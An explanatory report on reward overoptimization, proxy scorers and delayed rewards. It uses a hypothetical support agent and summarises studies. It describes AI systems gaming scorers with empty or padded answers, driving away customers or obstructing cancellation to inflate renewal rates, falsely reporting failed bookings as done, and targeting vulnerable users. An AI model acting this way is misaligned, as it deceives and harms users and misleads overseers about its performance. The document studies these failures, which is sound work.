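The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and grows as the new policy concentrates on outputs that the old one rarely produced. Picking the best of *n* outputs (*best-of-n*) gives a KL divergence of about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats, or 3.6 nats for the best of 100.

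The classic measurements come from Gao and colleagues and are now history, since they used models of the GPT-3 generation. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. With *d* = √KL, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

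best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone by *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The true score peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not overoptimize more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model.

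The number of labels matters most when outcomes are slow, but the 2022 study found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In a simplified model, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the permitted KL. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 labels, and the peak gain followed √log *M* closely. Under this law, increasing the number of labels from a thousand to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The law also implies that the permitted KL should grow only with log *M*.

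The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because plain log *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments also did not train a policy, and only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed set.

### Training against learned scores

More recent experiments train language models against learned scorers and track how often the models actually succeed. An *outcome reward model* grades a finished answer, and a *process reward model* grades each step. Most of the experiments use mathematics, where researchers can check answers immediately and so can detect a collapse in performance that the support company would not see for a year.

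One of these scorers, Skywork's process reward model, is very close to an outcome predictor because it estimates after each step the probability that the solution will succeed. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on competition problems with this estimate as the only reward. The average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then had the trained policy's answers to a second set of problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy scored 0.25 on these problems, and rewording lowered the trained policy's score from 0.64 to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain came from style.

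A second process reward model, which looks for the first mistake, gave a perfect score within 100 steps of training, while accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mistake. The problems were very hard for such a small policy, so it had little chance of scoring well by solving them, and the results might have been better on easier tasks.

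*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which the policy attempted the set problem, then appended a different problem that already had a correct solution, and received full marks. This behaviour emerged within 50 to 100 training steps with process reward models. With an outcome reward model, training looked smooth until it collapsed after step 400. The finished method requires exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With that rule, a process reward model produced a better policy than rewards for verified answers did. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy began to give empty answers around iteration 30 and still got high scores. Training against a scorer that had learned without labelled steps went much longer before failing.

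Results for agents are more mixed. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate ordinary software, using a learned judge that examines screenshots of the agent's work. On new tasks, these agents' success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than that of agents trained on hand-written success rules, which can reject valid solutions. With one of the two base models, two other learned judges led to about 25% success, against 30% with the rules. Each group had only 12 to 24 tasks for training and testing, and the evidence of success was visible to the judge on the screen. By contrast, a short-term proxy for later results failed in a simulated small business.

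A policy does not always exploit a judge's flaws, even obvious ones. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that a flaw matters only if the policy produces the flawed answer and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. They had planted flawed answers in the policy's earlier training, and three control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

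Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, where the flawed answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. A support agent is in a similar position when a customer needs something the product can't do.

### Critics that overestimate

Reinforcement learning has long used a similar predictor called a *critic*, a learned model that estimates future reward from a given point in an episode. In many methods built for games and robots, the agent takes the action that the critic rates highest, so the selection problem recurs at every step of the episode. If four actions are equally good and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of five points, the top-rated action will be overrated by about five points on average. With ten actions, it will be overrated by nearly eight.

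*Bootstrapping* can then compound the error. Final outcomes are slow to arrive, so the critic learns partly from its own later estimates:

training target = reward now + discount × highest estimate at the next step

A critic might estimate a customer's chance of renewing each week. An overestimate in week 40 would then raise the target for week 39, which would raise the target for week 38, and so on. If taking the maximum adds half a percentage point each week and nothing corrects it, the first week's estimate will be 26 percentage points too high after 52 weekly steps.

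One remedy is a *double estimator*, in which one critic picks the action and another, trained on different data, estimates its value. If their errors are independent, the second critic doesn't systematically overestimate the first one's choice. Another remedy is to use the lower of two critics' estimates. *Clipped double Q-learning* does this, and *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to learning from fixed data, describes it as widely used. For any single reply, the lower of two estimates with five-point errors is on average about three points too low. An underestimate is usually safer than an overestimate because it steers the agent away from the action during training.

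Too much pessimism, though, can reverse the true order of two actions, as *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose the critic estimates a 60% chance of success for a familiar reply, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and 70% for a new reply that is in fact better, with an uncertainty of 15 points. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 58% and 55%, so the agent chooses the familiar but worse reply.

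These results only partly apply to language models. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), language-model training either uses the critic only to make updates less noisy or drops it, as GRPO does. In both cases, no step takes a maximum over the critic's estimates. Bootstrapping can still pass on the critic's errors. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) addresses this by keeping estimates within the possible range of rewards and training the critic directly on observed outcomes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that conventional critics don't reliably improve with size, and gets better estimates from a critic that reasons in text before giving an estimate.

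The support company recreates the older problem in a different way. Its day-seven forecast estimates future reward, as a critic does, but the company uses the forecast in place of the reward rather than just to make the updates less noisy. Each update therefore favours the attempts with the highest forecasts. The company can't train directly on observed outcomes because it doesn't have them yet.

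### What a year's delay adds

Because renewals take a year to observe, the company has few labels for training its predictor. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That number is only a rough guide here, because renewals aren't comparisons of answers. With fewer labels, the predictor makes larger errors, so error makes up more of the highest forecast, and the maximum of a critic's estimates is too high by a larger amount.

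The labels also come from an earlier policy. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty, the policy's distance from its starting point, measured as √KL, grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. If that trend held for a year of daily updates, a one-year label delay would put the current policy 52 times as far from the one that produced the labelled conversations as a one-week delay would. The overoptimization curves peak at some fixed distance, so a long delay makes it much more likely that training passes the peak before anyone can measure it.

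Delayed outcomes also delay corrections to the critic. An agent that tries an overrated action normally gets a bad result soon afterwards, which lowers the critic's estimate. With a year's delay, the agent can repeat the action for a year, while bootstrapping spreads the overestimate to earlier steps. The collapses in the mathematics experiments took between about 30 and a little over 400 updates. At one update a day, most of them would be over before the first renewal, and training runs often make many more updates a day. Pessimism also holds back good new behaviours for longer, because their value stays uncertain until the first results come in.

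### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

The company could train several predictors and combine their forecasts. Suppose four of five predictors give a false promise a 90% chance of success and the fifth gives it 50%, while all five give a real workaround 78%. The promise scores higher than the workaround if the company averages the forecasts (82% to 78%), but lower if it uses the lowest forecast for each (50% to 78%).

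Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a setup like Gao and colleagues'. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. In best-of-*n* selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The lowest score and the average with a penalty both avoided overoptimization, but the plain average did not when the labels were noisy.

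Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the penalty had to have a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

All of this depends on the predictors making different mistakes. If *J* predictors have errors of variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, their average forecast has an error variance of

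σ² × [1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*]

As *J* grows, this falls towards ρσ² and no further. Applied to the best of 100 candidates from the start of the section, with σ² = 1, the formula gives:

| Predictors | Correlation of errors | Winning forecast | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five | 0 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 0.46 |
| Five | 0.5 | 3.17 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

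Five predictors with independent errors do better than any number of predictors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Real judges also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, which would have happened on almost no items if their errors had been independent.

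A penalty for disagreement can't catch an error that all the predictors share, because they don't disagree about it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal the errors they all share. Finding those errors takes outside evidence of quality. For the support company, the best such evidence is whether customers renew, which it doesn't know yet. If all five predictors learned from records in which the old agent kept its promises, all five will overrate a false promise. Training each on different customers, much as *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains two small critics on separate sets of prompts, would make some errors less similar. The predictors would still overrate false promises, since every customer in the records talked to the old agent.

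Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that errors shared by an ensemble's members persist in practice. They used real human preferences and built some ensembles from models that were pretrained separately, making them more diverse than Coste and colleagues' ensembles. On a summarisation task, best-of-*n* selection beat the original policy 90% of the time with these ensembles, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. But reinforcement learning against the more diverse ensembles still doubled the length of summaries. It also raised the share of assistant answers written as lists to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to the longer summaries, and most gave higher scores to the lists.

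Afrin and Shihab ran a newer test in which five judges chose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The full ensemble overstated the quality of the chosen answer less than single judges did, and it picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often. No other way of combining scores clearly beat the plain average, including the worst-case rule that had helped Coste and colleagues. However, the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed modest differences. The test also involved no training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) did train a model against an ensemble. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the ensemble's score kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator.

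Ensembles are therefore worth using at the support company, mainly because they reduce errors from small samples and noisy labels. They offer little protection against new behaviour that every predictor misjudges for the same reason.

### KL limits and early stopping

A KL penalty reduces the reward more the further the policy moves from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Either method can keep a policy from being optimised past the point where the gold score peaks, provided the developer knows roughly where that point is.

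A company with delayed outcomes can't see during training when real success peaks. It could save versions of the agent at several distances from the starting policy, give each to a random group of customers and compare renewals after a year. Small and large policies peaked at similar distances, so the best distance might also hold for the next agent. But the peak also moves with the predictor's size and data, and the comparison would need thousands of customers per version.

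Distance from the original model is also an imperfect measure of harm. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour at a low KL. Suppose training raises the share of conversations with a false promise from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else. The KL is only 1.6 nats, about the same as from picking the best of a dozen replies. A limit strict enough to prevent this increase would therefore also rule out most of the improvement the company wanted.

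## What can an agent do to a result that it is rewarded for months later?

If the support company waits a year and rewards the agent for actual renewals, the predictor's errors no longer matter. The agent gets no reward for a false promise that produces a good first week and a cancellation in December. But what the billing database records can still differ from what the company wants, and the agent now gains from influencing anything that happens before the entry is made.

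Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using causal diagrams. When an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent takes an action, it has a control incentive over every later state of its environment and every later reward in the episode. For the support agent, those states include the customer's attitude and the renewal record, as well as how well the product works for the customer and how hard it is to leave.

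### The world, the people and the records

The agent can change what the renewal rate is supposed to reflect, which for a subscription is mostly whether the product does what the customer needs. It can also influence the people whose choices produce the result, by changing what they believe, what they are used to and which alternatives they know about. Finally, it can change the rules for who counts as a customer and what counts as a renewal, or the records in the database on the day the company checks it.

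Knowing what an agent influences isn't enough to tell whether the influence is good. The company wants the agent to teach a customer to build reports, which influences a person, and to correct a duplicate entry, which changes a record. But if the agent breaks the data export so that customers can't easily leave, it changes the state of the world without making the product better.

Police records can diverge from the crime they are meant to measure. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, contrasts preventing crime with reducing reported crimes, and expects machine learning to widen such gaps because it can search so many strategies for ones that raise the measured quantity. Eckhouse, who studied police forces managed by statistics, notes that researchers usually see only the altered data. Rape reports are an exception because departments can reclassify them as "unfounded", meaning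 that the reported crime did not occur, and Eckhouse uses these decisions to measure manipulation. A support agent with access to the billing system could similarly close a cancellation request as a duplicate, which is a simple form of reward tampering.

### Several routes to a 70% renewal rate

Suppose a company has 100 customers. Eighty are a good fit for the product and renew at 70%, while the other 20 renew at 20%, so 60 customers renew when the agent does its ordinary work. The company calculates its renewal rate from the customers who still have an account in month eleven. If the agent gets the 20 to leave before then, perhaps by answering them slowly, 56 of the remaining 80 renew. The renewal rate rises from 60% to 70%, even though the company has lost four renewals.

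Removing a customer raises the expected renewal rate whenever that customer is less likely than average to renew. At first that includes someone with a 55% chance of renewing. Once the 20 are gone and the average is 70%, it also includes someone with a 65% chance.

The problem remains even if the company rewards individual conversations. Suppose a renewal earns 1, a lapse earns 0, and the training program discards conversations with customers who left before the count. If the program compares each reward with the overall average of 0.6, keeping one of the 20, whose average reward is 0.2, has an expected advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. A conversation that drives the customer away has no effect on the update. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to keep such customers and more likely to drive them away, even though no update directly rewards driving them away. The company could prevent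 this by counting everyone who signed up, so that the rate after the removals would be 56%.

Some English schools have similarly removed pupils before a count, a practice known as off-rolling. Schools Week's *Numbers alone can't tell us that off-rolling has taken place* describes groups of pupils whom schools took off the roll just before the census, in some cases to improve their published results.

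An agent can also raise the rate by making cancellation harder. If 10 of the 40 customers who want to leave give up before they find the right page, the database shows 70 renewals instead of 60. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon made it complicated to cancel Prime to stop customers from leaving. Customers had to confirm their decision on three pages. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* reports that Amazon called the process "Iliad", after the poem about the long siege of Troy. Amazon settled the case for a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. People designed that process, but an agent that controls the cancellation conversation could learn to make the conversation just as long.

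Discounts influence customers more openly, and their cost can come later. Suppose the agent offers half price in month eleven, and ten customers who were about to leave accept, along with 30 who would have paid in full. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) describes a similar pattern at a leading business software vendor, whose commission scheme paid salespeople more for deals closed in certain quarters. The salespeople agreed to much lower prices in those quarters, and the mispricing cost the company 6–8% of revenue.

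If a full-price renewal brings in $100, the renewal rate alone doesn't distinguish these methods from better service:

| What the agent does | Recorded rate | Customers who choose to renew | Renewal revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 60% | 60 | $6,000 |
| Solves the problems of 10 customers who would have left | 70% | 70 | $7,000 |
| Drives out 20 customers before the count | 70% | 56 | $5,600 |
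| Keeps 10 customers from cancelling | 70% | 60 | $7,000 |
| Offers a half-price deal that 40 accept | 70% | 70 | $5,000 |

Rewarding revenue instead of the rate would remove the incentive to drive customers out and to give discounts this widely. But obstructing cancellation would still earn the agent as much reward as solving problems. A discount for only the 10 customers who were leaving would bring in $6,500, so it would also look like an improvement. If those customers refused to pay full price the following year, the loss would come after the company had calculated the reward.

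Gaming doesn't always ruin the result. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied providers that find people jobs, as their contracts moved from partly to fully performance-based pay. They found that providers selected easier clients and gamed the scheme in other ways, with little effect on the programme's outcomes. Full performance pay seemed to increase job placements among people who were already easier to employ, but it did not make the jobs last longer.

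### Where legitimate influence ends

The company wants the agent to influence renewals, so it needs a way to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence. Owen (2019), in *What is off-rolling, and how does Ofsted look at it on inspection?*, explains how Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, makes this distinction when pupils leave a school. A school is off-rolling if it removes a pupil without a formal permanent exclusion, mainly in its own interest rather than the pupil's. This includes pressuring a parent to withdraw a child, but not a withdrawal that the parent clearly chose without pressure.

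By this test, the support agent may tell a customer that a rival product suits them better, if that is true and the decision is left to them. It may not drive them away with bad service. The database records both departures the same way, so the company can't tell them apart from the renewal rate. Ofsted has the same difficulty. Its report *Off-rolling* (2019) counted over 20,000 pupils who left their school's roll between years 10 and 11, when pupils are about 15, and Ofsted did not know where about half of them had gone. A statistical model picked out around 340 schools with exceptional movement two years running, but Ofsted warned that there could be legitimate reasons. Inspectors, who can question school leaders and consider parents' views, identified five schools that were off-rolling in one year, according to Schools Week.

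Honest information can also pressure people. A reader of Owen's post asked about a school that truthfully warns parents that their child is at risk of exclusion, after which they move the child. Ofsted replied that schools must never use the threat of exclusion to influence parents, but that a move without coercion is not off-rolling. The same warning could be coercive or not, depending on why and how the school gives it. A support agent might tell a departing customer that moving their data takes three weeks, which helps if the customer is planning the move. But if the agent has learned in training to mention this whenever anyone talks of leaving, because people then tend to stay, it is using a true statement to discourage them from leaving.

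Owen's test is easiest to apply when a person's interests are clear and don't change. But an agent that deals with customers for a year may also change what they want, and if it does, their later satisfaction is weaker evidence that it served them well.

### Why a longer delay adds both means and noise

A longer delay gives the agent more ways to affect the result. A customer may contact support a dozen times in a year, and every conversation can affect whether they renew. If the agent has software tools, it can also change account settings, schedule messages and grant credits, which continue to have effects after the conversation ends.

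Over months, more unrelated events affect the result, which makes it harder to learn what worked. Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 large advertising experiments with major US retailers and brokerages. The standard deviation of individual customers' spending was often ten times its mean, and an informative experiment could easily need more than 10 million person-weeks of data. A comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, apparently by Lewis or Rao, adds that long-run effects are even harder to measure because noise accumulates.

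Suppose a conversation adds a fixed amount to a customer's spending, and spending varies independently from week to week with standard deviation σ. Total spending over *T* weeks has a standard deviation of σ√*T*, so the number of customers needed to detect the effect grows in proportion to *T*. Measuring over a year takes 52 times as many customers as measuring over a week. (If the benefit recurs every week, a longer period helps instead.)

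Renewals are less noisy than spending because each customer either renews or doesn't. At a 60% renewal rate, the standard deviation is about 0.8 times the mean. If spending is as variable as Lewis and Rao describe, detecting a given percentage improvement in it would take about 150 times as many customers as detecting the same improvement in renewals. An agent rewarded for a business's profit would so get a much less informative signal than one rewarded for renewals.

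Some noise affects all customers at once. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential buyers for sales staff and is rewarded for actual sales. In car sales, Chinese New Year promotions alone can shift the number of potential buyers by 40–60% and bring in more casual browsers. Comparing conversations from the same week removes much of this shared variation, but not the effects of events in individual customers' lives, such as a new job or bankruptcy.

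The reward also carries little information for the amount of work it covers. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that training on long reasoning problems in 2024 and 2025 yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens (word fragments) the model generated. A renewal also provides at most one bit, which may have to cover a year of conversations.

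When outcomes are noisy, an agent learns crude methods with large effects faster than subtle improvements. To detect a two-point gain in renewals, a company needs thousands of customers in each of two groups, but to detect a rise from 60% to 70% it needs only about 360 in each. If better advice adds two points and obstructing cancellation adds ten, the effect of obstruction becomes detectable much sooner. The agent still has to try obstruction before training can reinforce it, so a long delay can strengthen the incentive to manipulate without making every manipulation easy to learn.

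### A simulated wholesaler

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) presents SMB Bench, which directly tests agents on delayed consequences. A language model buys fruit and vegetables over a 90-day quarter for a simulated wholesaler that sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Each morning the model starts a fresh conversation with only the business records and its own notes. It chooses what to order and, when the wholesaler can't fill a customer's order, whether to buy locally at about 2.5 times the normal price.

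In some quarters, customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short cost the wholesaler two-thirds of a customer's volume. The simulator grades the model once, after the last day:

profit = revenue − cost of goods sold − waste − compensation for short deliveries − operating costs − reserve for lost customers

The waste term includes a write-down of closing stock that the business can't expect to sell before it spoils. Without this write-down, a buyer could fill the warehouse in the last week and have the surplus valued at full cost. The reserve deducts 30% of the value of 28 days of lost orders. It covers attempts to save money by neglecting customers late in the quarter, when the resulting lost orders would fall after the final day.

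Both rules affected training. One run made the largest operating gain from its starting point, but it ordered 3,458 kg in the last five days, took an $808 write-off and finished below the profit it had to beat. In another case, the only successful run of four was the one that turned on protection for every customer on day 82, which left its reserve $226 to $398 lower than the others'.

The reserve covers only 28 days of lost orders, though. If a customer who ordered $100 of produce a day now orders $50, it deducts 28 × $50 × 0.3 = $420. If the orders stay low for a year, the loss on the same basis is $5,475. The simulator can also calculate how far its rules have reduced each customer's orders, while a real wholesaler would have to estimate this. After training, one model's notes included a plan to buy nothing on the last day because later arrivals would be "worthless at close". That plan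 follows the grading rules, but a real business would need stock the next morning.

Other simulators have no such reserve in their final score. In Chen, Narasimhan and Liu's *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a software company for 500 days and is scored on the cash it holds at the end. An agent trained on that score would gain from cutting product research shortly before the last day, because the score would not include any damage to later sales.

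Bansal and colleagues also trained a model with a short-term reward, scoring individual decisions about restocking onions using the estimated profit from each. The score rose, but the full quarter's value fell by an amount they don't report. The model had learned to order onions aggressively without regard to other products, even though products on the same truck share a delivery fee and all products share the same storage and cash.

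They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on longer stretches of business. Each group of four runs started from a restored morning between days 60 and 85 and continued to the end of the quarter. A run earned 1 if it finished with more profit than the archived run from that morning, and 0 otherwise. This reward included the later costs that the onion score had left out. On a business the model had not seen, it lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 before training. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it may be due to chance.

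### What current agents can do

Bansal and colleagues tested 16 models, and only three (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2) earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. They examined nine models more closely, in 323 quarters where short deliveries reduced later orders. In 69 of these quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the drop. In 12 (3.7%), it also protected all six customers within three days. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters but never acted on it in time.

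Bansal and colleagues work at Oro AI. The company builds shopping agents and runs a competition that rates them (ORO, *Anthropic Exposed AI Commerce's Biggest Problem. We're Fixing It*), so it has a commercial interest in tests that expose weaknesses in agents. Researchers elsewhere have found related weaknesses. When CEO-Bench appeared in June 2026, only three models ended with more money than they started with (The Decoder, *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*). The research group Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from experience (*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, 2026).

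These results make it less likely that today's agents often work out, during a task, how to manipulate a result months away, since most of them struggled even to notice how they were affecting their own customers. But the 3.7% figure understates what the best models can do. In the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon had protected every customer by day 14 and GPT-6 Astra nearly all of them, so they had little left to change. In one quarter Argon protected two customers on day 2, compared them on day 10 with four whose orders had roughly halved, and protected those four the same morning. Argon made this comparison to keep customers supplied, but an agent with the same ability could use it to find out which messages stop customers from leaving.

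Training may reinforce a delayed effect even if the agent doesn't understand it. After training, Qwen3.8-27B's reasoning recognised that empty shelves hide demand in 85.6% of cases, barely more than the 84.7% before, yet the number of times it withdrew protection from customers fell from 5.8 to 1.0 per quarter. Its instructions already told it to keep the protection on, so training seems to have made it more consistent rather than taught it a new strategy. The delays in training were at most 30 simulated days, and the model could affect customers only through the deliveries they received, whereas models in experiments with simulated buyers and voters can talk to them.

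## What happens when models are trained on the responses of users and markets?

Researchers and companies know far more about training on quick responses than about training on results that take months, because a person can rate a reply, choose a product or undo an edit within minutes. In the training cases below, the reward came immediately or, at the slowest, usually within an hour. These cases are direct evidence of what models learn when people's reactions determine the reward, but applying them to a twelve-month renewal requires extrapolation.

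### Which users a model learns to mislead

Companies have good reasons to train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since the ratings are free and a model that users like is good for business. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated such training to find out what else it produces. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by language models, who gave a thumbs-up to especially good conversations and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. They then trained the model on these ratings before the next round.

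The researchers chose four settings where they expected problems. In one, users tell a therapy chatbot that they badly want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and reward it for agreeing. In another, users ask political questions that reveal their opinions. In the third, the model tries to book a flight with a tool that returns an error the user can't see. In the last, users ask whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, then decide and continue the conversation. No conversation had more than two turns.

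The original model behaved well in almost every setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York given the weather. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

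The smoking case is the closest to a delayed outcome, because the reward depends partly on what the user does after the first reply. Simulated users who smoked had a good experience and tended to rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and users smoked far more often. The delay was only one turn of conversation, and Williams and colleagues accept that this setup is unrealistic.

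Every user in these first runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is also unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only a minority of exploitable users. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so other differences were enough for it to distinguish the two groups. Training favours this targeting because it wins approval from both groups, whereas treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one of them.

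The support company could easily miss such targeting. Suppose 2% of its customers are easy to pressure, and pressure raises their renewal rate from 50% to 90%. The overall renewal rate rises by only 0.8 points, and to detect that reliably the company would need to compare two groups of nearly 60,000 customers each. But each training update is computed from individual conversations, and in conversations with these customers, pressure raises the chance of renewal by 40 points.

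Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Scores often barely changed, and models trained with only 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model. The benchmarks don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

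The researchers also let one trained model write private reasoning before it replied, which it had never done in training. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. A developer who searched the reasoning for bad intentions would therefore rarely find any.

### What discarding bad examples does

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the remedy had worked.

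They then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often helped, but no version was best everywhere. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from lying about bookings, which users would probably have discovered anyway, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the trained model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that passed.

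Discarding an example also leaves the behaviour in it unpunished, as when the support company left out customers who had left before the count. Cursor had the same problem with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains Composer, its coding model. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs its own tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

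Cursor's model Composer often has to call a tool to read a file or run a command. Cursor's training program originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken calls as bad examples. One version of the veto treated harmful conversations the same way, but it did not clearly outperform the other versions. The approach may have worked better for Cursor because a program can recognise every broken call, whereas a judge can miss manipulation.

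In a second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which are often desirable. It did so because part of its reward came from the edits it made. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. The model then earns more on average by asking whenever an edit has less than an even chance of success. With these rewards it would still make the safer edits, but a quirk in Cursor's actual reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The editing rate would have dropped steeply if the company had not changed the reward. A support agent could similarly pass difficult customers to a colleague, so that any cancellation counts against someone else.

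### How much dishonesty comes with winning an audience

In a market, people choose between messages instead of rating one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote competing messages about the same item, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict what each person thought of the messages. El and Zou instructed the models to be truthful.

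GPT-4o then checked the messages that the models wrote about new items. It flagged the following percentages:

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Imitating winners | Also predicting thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
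| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Some of the large relative increases are small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, about 15 pitches misrepresented the product instead of about 9. The difference has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point, so it could be due to chance. It also came with almost no gain in success, since this version of Qwen won only 50.08% of its contests with the original.

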